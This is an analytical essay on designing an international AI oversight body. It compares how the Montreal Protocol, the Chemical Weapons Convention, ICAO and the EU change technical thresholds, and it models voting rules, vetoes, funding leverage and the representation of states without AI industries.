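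Both triggers would fail if the panel had to agree unanimously that the evidence was good enough. In a panel of forty, any ten members could have the right to demand a council vote. To prevent constant alarms, each member could sign only one demand a year, which would limit the council to four such votes annually.

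## Changing the rules without a new treaty

Most treaties on technical subjects put the core duties in a main text that is slow to amend, and the lists and numbers in annexes that states can change more easily. For example, the main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) bans every chemical weapon, and an annex lists the chemicals that need the closest monitoring.

Article XV of the CWC sets out both procedures. Amending the main text requires a special conference, which meets only if at least a third of the parties support it. At the conference, a majority of all the parties must vote for the amendment and none may vote against it. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it. A change to the list of chemicals, however, can bind every party without a conference or ratification.

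If an AI treaty put its compute threshold in such an annex, the founders would have to decide who may change the annex and what happens to a state that disagrees with a change. The Montreal Protocol, the CWC, ICAO and the European Union have each settled these questions differently.

### Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol

Under the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the parties can use an "adjustment" to change the limit on a chemical the treaty already covers. An adjustment binds every party without ratification. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. By 2018 the parties had made adjustments at seven meetings and amended the protocol five times.

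The secretariat must circulate a proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that decides on it. The parties must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The UN then notifies every party, and six months later the adjustment binds all of them, including any that voted against it.

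One adjustment closely resembles a change to a compute threshold. In December 1995 the parties lowered a number in the formula that capped HCFCs, a group of chemicals that had replaced more harmful ones, from 3.1 to 2.8, according to the UN Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. The change bound all parties from 5 August 1996, eight months after the vote, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). The UN took two of those months to send out the formal notice.

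The Kigali Amendment of 2016 had to go through the slower process of ratification because it added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, and these do not harm the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate. It came into force in 2019 for the states that had ratified it. The United States, which had helped to negotiate it, ratified only in 2022. Once a state has ratified, the other parties can tighten its HFC limits by adjustment without asking its parliament again.

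Under an AI treaty with the same division, states could lower a training threshold by adjustment. They would need an amendment to limit something new, such as the calculations a finished model performs when it runs.

### Tacit acceptance and the Novichok agents

The CWC uses tacit acceptance, a procedure by which a rule change binds states that do not object within a set time. It has five steps:

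1. A state party sends a proposal to the director-general, who has 60 days to evaluate it.
2. The OPCW's governing council, called the Executive Council, makes a recommendation within 90 days of receiving the proposal.
3. Every party then has 90 days to object. If none does, the recommendation stands.
4. If even one party objects, the full conference decides at its next session, by a two-thirds vote if it cannot reach consensus.
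5. The director-general announces the approved change, and it binds every party 180 days later unless the states choose another period.

Because the first two periods overlap, an undisputed change takes about 360 days. The members changed the list of chemicals for the first time after the Salisbury attack of March 2018, and that change took much longer.

In April 2018 Russia, which Britain had accused of the attack, suggested that the director-general draft a change. But *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) points out that only a state party can propose one. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands did so on 16 October. On 14 January 2019, 90 days later, the Executive Council recommended their proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it.

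Russia had meanwhile proposed five additions of its own as a package. In February the Executive Council voted to reject them all, largely because the secretariat found that one of the five did not meet the requirements for the list. On 9 April, a few days before the deadline, Russia objected to the joint proposal, and Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's package.

Both proposals therefore went to the full conference. Russia revised its package, and on 27 November 2019 the conference adopted the two proposals together by consensus. Russia had changed its position after the other states accepted its additions, according to the Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The new list bound all parties from 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). That was 600 days after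 the first proposal. Russia could not stop the change alone, but it delayed the change by about eight months and got its own chemicals onto the list.

The OPCW told states to review their national laws, and gave those already working with the new chemicals at undeclared sites until 2 October 2020 to declare them. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021) gives 5 February 2021 as the date the changes took effect for Canada. That is eight months after the OPCW's date for all states, although Canada had co-sponsored the proposal.

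In August 2020, two months after the list changed, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent that was not on the list. According to Kelle, its structure combined features of several of the chemicals states had just added. Using it was still illegal, because the treaty's main text bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but the reporting and inspection rules for listed nerve agents did not apply. An AI treaty with a similar annex would also need a broad ban in its main text.

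### ICAO's standards and the right to differ

ICAO makes rules quickly for an international body, but lets individual states opt out of them. Under its founding convention, reprinted in the United Nations Treaty Series (1948), its council can adopt a standard by a two-thirds vote. The council now has 36 members, so 24 governments can set a standard for all 193 member states. The standard fails only if a majority of them registers disapproval, normally within three months. According to ICAO, this has not happened in over 70 years.

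A state that finds it impracticable to follow a standard must notify ICAO of the "difference" between the standard and its own practice, and ICAO informs the other members. The state has broken no rule, but its airlines may face restrictions. If an aircraft falls short of an airworthiness standard, its certificate must record the shortfall, and it may not fly internationally without the permission of each country it enters.

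Drafting a standard typically takes about two years, according to ICAO. After the council adopts it, roughly four months pass before it becomes effective and another four before states have to apply it. States must file any differences between their own rules and the standard at least a month before it applies. A recent set of environmental standards for new aircraft became effective on 3 August 2026 and applies from 1 January 2027, as reported in ATC News' *New aircraft will face stricter environmental standards*.

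Letting countries opt out of standards works in aviation because other countries can turn an aircraft away, but they cannot turn away an AI system that escapes from a data centre in a country that opted out. ICAO's procedure would suit rules on how developers report accidents, where a few countries opting out would do limited harm. It would work poorly for a limit on dangerous training, because the countries most likely to opt out are the ones whose companies want to exceed the limit.

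### Delegated acts in the European Union

The EU's AI Act already sets a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities", which gives its developer extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks and reporting incidents. Lawmakers revised the act in 2026 but kept this threshold, as the text of 27 July in the European Commission's *Article 51* shows.

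The Commission, the EU's executive, can change the number by a delegated act, which is a rule it makes under a power lawmakers have lent it. The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the steps. The Commission consults experts from every member state, adopts the act, and sends it to the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where the governments sit. Either body can stop the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by another three. Under the EU's founding treaties, the Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of the governments.

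If neither objects, the new threshold applies in every member state. It also applies to American and Chinese developers that sell models there, although their governments have no part in the procedure.

The Parliament or the Council can revoke the Commission's power at any time. Otherwise it lasts for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless either opposes renewal. Revoking the power does not cancel acts already in force, so a badly chosen threshold could remain in force after the Commission loses the authority to set it.

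The AI Act also lets the Commission apply the extra duties to a single model below the threshold if it finds the model as capable as those above it. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. An AI body with this power could deal with one dangerous model while its members were still arguing about where to reset the threshold.

### Lowering a threshold tenfold

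Suppose an AI treaty requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ FLOP. On 1 January the body's staff finish a proposal to lower the threshold to 10²⁴. One state party, home to a large developer, opposes the change and has few allies.

Under the Montreal Protocol's procedure, the parties can vote on 1 July at the earliest, and the new threshold can apply from the following January. If they don't meet until November and the formal notice takes two months, as in 1995, the threshold applies from the following July. It binds the opposing state even though that state lost the vote.

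Under the CWC's procedure, a friendly government would first have to put the proposal forward, since the staff cannot. The council recommends it by 1 April. If nobody objects by the end of June, the new threshold applies in late December. But the opposing state objects, so the proposal waits for the yearly conference in November. There the state either loses the vote or drops its objection in return for something it wants, and the threshold applies around the following June.

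Under ICAO's procedure, the proposal would normally go through two years of drafting and consultation. Even if the council skips this and adopts the proposal in January, states need not apply it until September. By then the opposing state has filed a difference, and its developer continues as before.

Under the EU's procedure, the staff play the Commission's role. They consult national experts for a month and adopt the change in February. It takes effect in May, or in August if the members extend the period for objections. The opposing state can stop it only by persuading enough others to object in time.

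| Procedure | Time needed | Who can block the change | Who is bound unwillingly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol adjustment | At least 12 months, or about 18 if the parties meet in November | More than a third of the parties voting, or half of either group of countries | Any party |
| CWC annex change | About 12 months, or 20 in the Novichok case | More than a third of the parties voting at the conference, though one party can cause delay | Any party |
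| ICAO standard | Eight months from adoption, after about two years of drafting | 13 of the 36 council members, or a majority of all member states | No state that files a difference |
| EU delegated act | Three to six months from adoption, plus drafting | The Commission, by proposing nothing; the Parliament; or a qualified majority of governments | Any member state, and foreign developers selling in the EU |

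The EU's procedure is the fastest because a permanent executive can start it at any time without convening a conference. But the EU also has a directly elected parliament and a court that can annul a delegated act. If an AI body copied only the speed, its secretariat would have the Commission's freedom with much less supervision.

None of the four is as fast as some researchers want. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent treaty proposals, including one that would have states meet at least once a year to review the threshold. It also cites Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, who argue for revisions as often as every couple of months. If the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold that takes a year to come into force will only offset the fall that happened in the meantime.

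The founders can avoid some of this delay by agreeing on several steps in advance. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to cut their use of CFCs to a quarter of the 1986 level by 1994 and to zero by 1996, without another vote in between. An AI treaty could cut its threshold to a third of the previous level every January unless a qualified majority voted to skip a step. The threshold would then keep falling even if the council deadlocked, whereas under the four procedures above a deadlock leaves an outdated threshold in place. The schedule would still be a guess about future technology, so it should end after a few steps and require a new decision.

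### How states could abuse a fast procedure

A procedure that can lower a threshold can usually raise it too. In 2018 the Montreal Protocol's parties used an adjustment to allow small amounts of HCFCs for a few more purposes, including the manufacture of rocket engines, which did little harm. According to the *Report on ICAO Council 210th session*, ICAO's council has also considered changing a standard on pilot licences to "render compliant a practice used by some States". The practice may well have been safe, but an AI council could excuse a violation in the same way. If a member's leading developer trained a model above the limit, that member's allies could raise the limit afterwards.

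The treaty could make limits harder to loosen than to tighten, for instance by requiring three-quarters of the votes to raise a threshold but only a simple majority to lower it. However, this would make it very difficult to reverse an abusive tightening, such as the bloc's lowering of the threshold in the forty-state example. To limit this risk, a tightening passed by a simple majority could lapse after two years unless a larger majority confirmed it. The drawback is that a deadlock at that point could bring back a dangerously loose limit.

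States can also present a political decision as a technical one. In the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the threshold for regulating a model ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. A council could move from the top of that range to the bottom by changing one number in an annex. But the rule would then cover training runs that 16 H100 chips can finish in under a day, so it would apply to many university laboratories as well as the big developers.

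The CWC allows fast changes to its annexes only on matters "of an administrative or technical nature". But every change to the list of chemicals can use the fast procedure, and for the other annexes the states decide whether a change qualifies, so a large enough majority can call almost anything technical. A limit on the size of the change would leave less room for interpretation. For example, the treaty could let the council move the threshold by up to a factor of ten in any two years and require an amendment for anything beyond that.

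Pushing a political decision through an easier procedure can also damage the body. Without amending the convention, the OPCW's members voted in 2018 to give its staff the power to name who carried out chemical attacks. The vote did political damage, according to CBW Events, which reports on these meetings. At the 2019 conference that added the Novichok agents, Russia and China attacked the budget, and the United States suggested that they wanted to prevent the staff from naming attackers.

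Small delegations also may not have time to read every proposal, and a government's silence shows agreement only if someone there has read it. If an AI body sends out 60 changes a year and allows 90 days to object to each, about 15 are open at any time. A large country can assign a team to them, while a small one may have a single official who also covers data protection and telecoms. A majority that wanted to avoid scrutiny could send out its most controversial change during a busy month.

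ICAO manages more than 12,000 standards, recommended practices and procedures, and some of its members struggle to keep up. A paper for ICAO's Assembly asked the council to investigate why states around the world have trouble meeting the dates for applying certain standards. A ministry without the staff to apply a standard probably also has little time to analyse the next draft. The fact that a majority of members has never blocked a standard could therefore mean that the drafts are good, or that 97 governments are unlikely ever to object to anything within three months.

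An AI body could collect routine changes and send them out on two fixed dates a year. It could also pay for a technical office that works only for small states, and let any five members double the time for objections except in an emergency. States should be able to object to one item in a batch and accept the rest. The Executive Council rejected all five proposals in Russia's first package largely because of one. Batching can also let a bad proposal pass because it is grouped with several good ones.

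Letting a single state force a debate protects small countries, but it also lets any state demand concessions in return for dropping its objection. Russia wanted only modest additions in 2019, and they were adopted by consensus. A state that wanted to protect its own AI company could do much more harm with eight months of delay. If the treaty required five objections to send a change to the full assembly, no state could delay the change alone, but small countries that shared a concern could still force a debate.

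### Can silence bind a state?

International law traditionally binds states only to rules they have accepted, and critics of tacit acceptance say that silence isn't acceptance. A government may stay silent because it missed the deadline, was in the middle of an election, or had no one who understood the proposal. Its parliament may never hear of the change. A parliament that ratified an AI treaty with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could find three years later that the threshold had been lowered without its vote, and that its universities now need foreign permission for ordinary research.

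States noticed this problem early. When Panama signed ICAO's convention, it added a statement that it understood the technical annexes to be "recommendations only, and not binding obligations".

The usual reply is that states consented to the procedure when they joined. Their parliaments could read the clause on annexes before ratifying the treaty, and they can leave if they dislike the results. This is a good answer for changes that a careful reader could have foreseen, but a tenant who agrees that the rent will rise with inflation has not agreed to whatever rent the landlord may choose. The reply also depends on states being able to leave in practice. If the other members cut off the supply of AI chips to any state that withdraws, a state's decision to stay is weak evidence of consent.

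A ratification rule also treats silence as refusal, even when a government has simply not got round to ratifying. If a country that hosts large developers does nothing for six years, its neighbours remain exposed to a danger that they never accepted either. Tacit acceptance is easiest to defend where one country's inaction puts others at risk, as with a training threshold, and hardest for rules with only domestic effects.

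A compromise is to let the change bind states internationally but give parliaments a short time to object first. Each government could be required to submit a proposed change to its parliament within ten days, and a parliament's vote against it would count as that state's objection. Other states could still outvote the objection, but an official could no longer commit a state just by staying silent.

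### What the fast procedure must never reach

The CWC excludes some annex provisions from the fast procedure. States need a full amendment to change the rules on challenge inspections (short-notice inspections of one state's territory at another's request) or parts of the annex on protecting confidential information. These seemingly technical provisions determine how far foreign inspectors can intrude and what happens to the secrets they see.

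An AI treaty should reserve at least the following for a full amendment with ratification:

- **The fast procedure itself.** A majority that can rewrite the procedure can remove every limit on it. When the Montreal Protocol's parties wanted adjustments to cover global warming figures as well, they put this into the Kigali Amendment.
- **Votes and seats.** The Montreal Protocol originally required the states voting for an adjustment to account for at least half of total consumption of the chemicals, which favoured the industrial countries. The parties replaced this test with separate majorities of developing and other countries through the London Amendment of 1990, which needed ratification.
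- **The mandate and the list of things the body may not do.** Otherwise a council could give itself authority over a new technology by adding a line to an annex.
- **Inspectors' rights of entry and the protection of what they learn.** A majority could use a small change in either to search a rival's laboratories or pass on its secrets.
- **The conditions and time limits for emergency powers.** The MIRI draft's emergency changes to thresholds last thirty days, and a council that could turn thirty days into three hundred by a quick vote would have removed the safeguard.
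- **The rules for dismissing leaders, leaving the treaty and closing the body.** Those in power have the strongest interest in changing these.

Compute thresholds and other figures that depend on the state of technology should stay out of these reserved provisions. Time limits and voting majorities do not become outdated in the same way, so the treaty can safely fix them.

Parties will still sometimes disagree about which procedure a change requires. Redefining "training", for example, might be a technical correction or a way to bring thousands of new companies under inspection. The council that wants the change should not make the final decision about this. If a tenth of the parties challenge its choice of procedure, an outside court could rule within a fixed period, such as 30 days, and the change would not take effect until it ruled. In an emergency, the council could apply a temporary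 limit while the court decides.

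## Dividing control through seats, votes, vetoes and money

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, governments argued over who should control an international authority for atomic energy but never agreed. AI researchers usually treat that failure as a warning, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), although a few have revived one of the plans proposed at the time.

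### The 1946 plans for atomic energy

Five consultants to the US State Department wrote the first detailed plan, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946). It proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own and run every activity that could quickly lead to a bomb, from uranium mines to the plants that made the explosive material. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence. Historians call the report the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Dean Acheson, who led the State Department's committee, and David Lilienthal, who chaired the consultants.

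The organisation chapter of *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reprinted by Atomic Archive, sets no voting rule. It suggests that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, could examine the Authority's budget and investigate its conduct, much as US congressional committees oversee federal agencies. The main protection against a takeover is that the charter would spread the plants and stockpiles among nations. The Authority could not defend a plant against the host country's army, and any UN guard would be little more than a token. But if one country seized the plants on its territory, others would still have similar plants on theirs. The seizure would alert everyone, and the country would need a year or more to make enough bombs to influence a war.

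An AI body could spread its declared data centres among states for the same reason. But this would not provide the year of warning, because a state that seized a data centre holding a finished model could copy the model and use it the same day.

Bernard Baruch, a financier chosen by President Truman, presented the American plan to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority and added fixed penalties for violations. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists five offences, including illegal possession of a bomb and seizure of the Authority's plants. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto sanctions. Baruch wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements" on atomic energy. He argued that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, too soon for a long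 debate.

Neither Acheson nor Lilienthal accepted this addition. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, their plan relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates received the speech warmly but privately criticised the veto clause as "unrealistic".

The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied within a week with a draft convention to ban atomic weapons, and insisted that the veto should stay "in any circumstances", as quoted in Press' *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* (1946). He set out his objections more fully in a February 1947 speech, printed in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He said the American plan postponed the ban until a complete system of control was working, while the United States went on making bombs and using them to pressure other countries. He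 also argued that ending the veto would break the Charter and treat the great powers as the most likely cheats.

Gromyko agreed that violators must be punished and said it was naive to believe that the veto might prevent this. This was his weakest argument, since a permanent member that broke the rules would have good reason to veto its own punishment. But he conceded that the control body could decide on inspections by majority, as long as sanctions stayed with the Security Council. The American delegate, Warren Austin, answered that the two sides now agreed on punishment and differed only on a point of law.

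The Soviet Union could rely on only one ally, Poland, among the commission's twelve members. In March 1947 Gromyko told the Security Council that a majority in the control body might make one-sided decisions, and that his country could not let such a majority decide the fate of its economy. His fear was reasonable, because the Authority would have owned part of each country's energy supply.

The commission had already approved a report based on the American plan in December 1946, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote achieved nothing because the Soviet Union, whose participation mattered most, had not agreed to be bound by the plan. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

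The Baruch Plan might have failed even if it had kept the veto. According to the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. They were also building their own bomb, so the clause removing the veto may have been more an excuse for rejecting the plan than the reason they rejected it.

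Even so, the incentives behind the refusal would apply to any similar body. Weak countries gain from a body that can punish great powers because they could never do so alone, while great powers can protect themselves without it and would lose some freedom by joining. The United States also protected its own position, by offering to give up its bombs only once the controls worked. An AI oversight body would most need the United States and China, which could also most easily refuse to join. Its founders would have to offer them enough control to make joining acceptable, but not so much that they could exempt themselves from every rule.

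### How many votes to require

A vote threshold has to let necessary measures through and stop abusive ones. In an invented example, a council has 20 members, and each backs a necessary measure with probability 0.8 and an abusive one with probability 0.4. If the members decide independently, the chance that a measure gets at least *m* votes is:

chance of passing = sum, for *k* from *m* to 20, of C(20, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(20 − *k*)

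Here *p* is the probability that one member votes in favour, and C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members out of 20. With 11 votes required, necessary measures pass 99.7% of the time and abusive ones 12.8%. Raising the requirement to 14 blocks about eight more necessary measures in a hundred, but makes an abusive measure about twenty times less likely to pass. Requiring unanimity blocks practically all abusive measures, but also about 99% of necessary ones.

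Governments don't decide independently, however, because they have allies, creditors, and suppliers of weapons and chips. There are two simple ways to add this to the example.

In the first, eight members form a bloc that always votes together. The bloc still backs 80% of necessary measures and 40% of abusive ones, and the other twelve members still decide independently. A measure needs 14 votes to pass, so an abusive one that the bloc supports needs only six of the other twelve.

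In the second, a great power presses the whole council to back one abusive measure in five. Each member then backs that measure with probability 0.8 and each of the other abusive measures with probability 0.3, so the average is still 0.4 (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3).

| Votes required | Necessary measure passes (independent votes) | Abusive measure passes (independent votes) | Abusive measure passes (bloc of eight) | Abusive measure passes (pressure on all) |
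|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 of 20 | 99.7% | 12.8% | 36.7% | 21.3% |
| 14 of 20 | 91.3% | 0.65% | 13.4% | 18.3% |
| 20 of 20 | 1.2% | Almost never | Almost never | 0.2% |

The qualified majority of 14 loses most of its value in both cases. Against the bloc, it lets through about twenty times as much abuse as the independent calculation predicts. The other twelve members cannot reach 14 votes alone, so the bloc can also stop anything it dislikes, and necessary measures pass only 80% of the time.

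Under pressure, a threshold of 14 is hardly better than one of 11. Even a threshold of 19 would let through 1.4% of abusive measures, and only unanimity brings the figure below 1%. Founders who expect this kind of pressure will therefore gain more by reducing it than by raising the threshold. A secret ballot would help, because a great power could not check whether a member had obeyed its threat. But parliaments and voters could not check how their own representatives voted either, so secrecy suits elections to the council better than votes on its rules. Staggered terms would also help, because a bloc would have to win several elections in a row to fill the council.

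All the probabilities are guesses, and 0.4 may be too low for a disguised abusive measure. If a bloc presents its plan as a technical correction and each member backs it with probability 0.6, the plan has a 25% chance of getting at least 14 votes, even if members decide independently.

### What a veto gives its holder

In 1954, the economists Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik proposed a way to measure voting power. In their model, the members of a council vote for a proposal one at a time, in random order. The member whose vote first gives the proposal enough support to pass is pivotal. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which that member is pivotal.

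The Security Council has 15 members, and a decision needs nine votes, including those of all five permanent members (in practice they can also abstain without blocking it). An elected member is therefore pivotal only if it comes ninth and all five permanent members have come before it. The chance of coming ninth is 1 in 15. The eight members ahead of it could be any of 3,003 groups, of which 84 contain all five permanent members. This gives:

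index of one elected member = (1 ÷ 15) × (84 ÷ 3,003) ≈ 0.19%

The ten elected members together have about 1.9%, and the permanent members have the other 98.1%. Each permanent member has 19.6%, about 105 times as much as an elected member.

More elected seats would change this very little. Before 1966 the council had six elected members and required seven votes. By the same method, those six had 1.3% of the power between them, so adding four seats raised the elected members' combined share by about half a percentage point. The index assumes that every order is equally likely and ignores persuasion, but it still shows that a seat gives little power when others hold vetoes. Seven elected members can, however, block a measure together by withholding their votes.

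Suppose the United States and China hold vetoes on the invented council of 20, and decisions still need 14 votes. Each veto holder then has an index of 29.5%, and each other member has 2.3%. If decisions needed only 11 votes, each veto holder's index would rise to 38.2% and each other member's would fall to 1.3%. A high voting threshold therefore also limits the veto holders' power, because they have to win over more of the other members.

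The two vetoes would block many necessary measures. If both holders vote independently with the same probabilities as everyone else, necessary measures pass 61% of the time instead of 91%, while the share of abusive measures that pass falls only from 0.65% to 0.32%. Vetoes are more useful when a great power can pressure the rest of the council. If its rival resists the pressure, has a veto and would back only 40% of the abusive measures, the share that passes falls from 18.3% to about 7.5%. But a veto mainly protects the state that holds it. China could veto unfair limits on Chinese laboratories, but it wouldn't have the same reason to protect laboratories in Kenya.

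The effect of a veto also depends on which decisions it covers. Nuclear inspection came to resemble Gromyko's concession of February 1947. The IAEA's board decides by majority whether to report a state, and the Security Council, with its vetoes, decides on sanctions. In February 2006 the board voted by 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran's nuclear programme to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions that December. A permanent member could have blocked the sanctions but not the report. (The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran later allowed UN sanctions to return without any permanent member being able to veto them.)

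This division suits an AI body fairly well. A great power that could veto an inspection or a finding could keep other countries from learning that it was training a dangerous model. If it can veto only the punishment, other countries still learn of the danger and can respond themselves, for instance by refusing to sell it chips. The body could not force a great power to stop, but Baruch's proposal would not have solved that problem either, because a vote to punish a country with a large army has little effect unless others are willing to fight it.

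Founders can also offer weaker kinds of veto. A delaying veto could hold up a decision for 60 days and then lapse. A joint veto would require two great powers to act together, so neither could block a decision alone to protect itself. The rules could also bar a state from voting in its own case. The UN Charter already requires a party to a dispute to abstain from Security Council votes on settling it peacefully, but this rule does not cover votes on sanctions. Since 2022, the General Assembly has also met to debate every veto cast in the Security Council, which embarrasses the state that cast it but does not overturn the veto.

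A treaty's voting rules can give one member a veto that no clause mentions. The International Monetary Fund gives its members votes roughly in line with their financial stake. The United States has about 16.5% of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85%, so none of those can pass without it. Founders should therefore check whether any weighted voting rule would let one member block a decision alone.

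### Seats for the advanced states, or two majorities

The IAEA guarantees technically advanced countries seats on its 35-member board but gives none of them a veto. Each year the outgoing board designates 13 members from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, partly by region. The general conference elects the other 22 for two-year terms. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the 22 elected members can outvote the 13 designated ones. The budget needs two-thirds, so the designated members can block it if they vote together.

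An AI treaty could similarly reserve seats for the countries most advanced in AI, so that membership would change as the industry moved. But deciding which countries qualify can become political. In 1977 the IAEA's board gave Egypt the designated African seat that South Africa had held, although South Africa had a much larger nuclear industry, because many governments wanted to isolate the apartheid regime. An AI body could limit such choices by ranking countries on published figures, such as the capacity of their declared data centres, but countries might then build data centres to win seats.

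The IAEA also shows why founders should get the seats right at the start. In 1999 its members approved an amendment to enlarge the board from 35 to 43. Two-thirds of members had to accept the amendment for it to enter into force, and 25 years later it still had not done so.

Requiring separate majorities in two groups of states, as the Montreal Protocol does for adjustments, gives each group a collective veto. The Global Environment Facility, which funds environmental projects in poorer countries, also requires two majorities when its council votes. A decision needs the support of 60% of the participating countries and of donors that provided 60% of the contributions.

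Suppose ten members of the invented council host large AI developers and ten do not, and every decision needs six votes from each group. If all members vote independently, necessary measures pass 93.5% of the time and abusive ones 2.8%, which is slightly less protection against abuse than a single threshold of 14 votes gives. But if all eight members of the bloc belong to one group, an abusive measure passes 6.6% of the time, compared with 13.4% under the single threshold, because the bloc controls its own group but still needs the votes of six independent members in the other.

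If the bloc has four members in each group, the figure rises to 23.5%, which is worse than under the single threshold. Requiring two majorities protects the council only when the likely opponents are in different groups. Dividing members into rich and poor countries would give little protection against a bloc led by one great power with allies in both groups.

Few countries host frontier developers, and if only three qualified for the first group, any two of them could block any decision. Founders could widen the group to include countries that make chips or chipmaking machines, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. That would give the United States and China strong influence without letting either stop a decision alone. They may refuse to join on those terms, in which case the founders could offer them the narrower veto over sanctions.

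Guaranteeing a great power a seat does not ensure that it will join. A 1994 agreement reserved a seat on the council of the International Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, for the country with the largest economy. That was in effect the United States, which has never joined.

### Money as a hidden vote

The Acheson–Lilienthal report treated control of the budget as a proper way to oversee the Authority. That works when the members decide on the budget together, but if one member pays so much that the body cannot manage without its money, that member gains a hidden vote.

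International bodies are funded mainly by assessed contributions, which members must pay, usually according to the size of their economies, and by voluntary contributions, which members can often reserve for particular purposes. In the early 2020s, assessed contributions covered less than a fifth of WHO's budget, and it depended heavily on voluntary money. A donor could therefore support a programme it liked without winning a vote on priorities. If a similar share of an AI body's budget were voluntary, a government could fund inspections of its rivals' data centres and give nothing for inspections of its own.

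Assessed contributions are safer, but a state can refuse to pay them too. Under the UN Charter, a member that owes two years' contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly. By 1964 the Soviet Union owed that much because it rejected the charges for peacekeeping. The United States threatened to enforce the rule, and the Assembly avoided a confrontation by taking almost no votes that session. In 1965 the United States gave way and reserved the right to withhold its own contributions.

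In 1985 the US Congress passed a law to cut the American contribution unless the largest payers got more votes on the UN budget. Changing the votes would have required amending the UN Charter, so in December 1986 the General Assembly agreed instead to seek consensus on the size of the budget. This gave the United States something close to a budget veto without changing the formal voting rules.

The IAEA, a nuclear inspectorate, has faced the same pressure. When its general conference rejected the credentials of Israel's delegation in 1982, the United States stopped taking part and withheld its payments. It returned the following year, after the agency confirmed that Israel was still a full member. Many people would sympathise with the American position, but another state could use the same method to protect a country that was breaking the rules.

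Withholding money from an international body does not always make it reverse a decision. In 2011 the members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14. American law then required the United States to stop paying its 22% share of the budget. UNESCO cut its programmes but did not reverse the decision, and in 2013 the United States lost its vote. An AI inspectorate might find a funding cut harder to withstand, because dangerous training could continue while the inspectorate had too few inspectors.

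Founders can weaken this leverage by capping the share that any state may pay, funding inspections from assessed contributions and building a reserve. A reserve of half a year's budget could replace a missing 22% for about 2.3 years (0.5 ÷ 0.22). If no state paid more than 10%, the same reserve could replace any one state's share for at least five years. But the lower cap would require poorer members to pay more, and a great power that paid less might also expect less influence and be less willing to join.

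The body could instead charge developers for licences and inspections. It would then depend less on governments but more on the companies. If licence fees paid most of its salaries, the body would lose money by refusing a licence. A fixed annual charge on large data centres would be better, because the body would collect the same amount whether or not it approved a training run. Contributions in kind need limits as well, because a state that lends most of the experts and computers the body uses can withdraw them as easily as it can stop a payment.

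### The claims of states without an AI industry

Most countries have no frontier developer, and some governments that do may ask why the others should have a say. One answer is that these countries share the danger from an escaped AI system but, like Kenya, have no developer at home to regulate. They are also bound by limits that may prevent them from ever building an industry. Mia Mottley complained in Bridgetown that small states rarely influence the rules that affect them. Her complaint could apply both to rules too weak to protect her country and to rules strict enough to hold it back.

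Earlier nuclear agreements offered such states benefits as well as protection. The Acheson–Lilienthal report suggested that countries could bid for the safer power plants, so that those with little coal, oil or water power could offer more and get them first. Under the NPT, countries without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them, while the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Many of these countries complain that the nuclear powers have not kept their promises. An AI treaty that promised access to safe models in return for accepting limits would need to specify how much access, by when, and what happens if the advanced states fail to provide it. Without those terms, states would have to accept the limits immediately but might never receive the benefits.

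A reasonable objection to giving these countries equal votes is that they lose little when the council stops a training run in California, so they may vote for limits that are too strict. They may also sell their votes. Critics have long accused Japan of using development aid to win the support of small states in the International Whaling Commission, whose members include landlocked Mongolia. Countries with no direct interest in a decision can be cheap to influence, so a large group of them would attract a great power looking for a majority.

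Separate majorities deal with part of this problem by preventing countries without developers from imposing a limit alone and advanced countries from relaxing one alone. Reserved seats can also represent interests that a simple division between these two groups would miss. The International Seabed Authority reserves six of the 36 seats on its council for developing countries with special interests, such as landlocked and island states. An AI council could reserve seats for countries that rely on foreign models for public services, or that have too few specialists to respond to a cyberattack.

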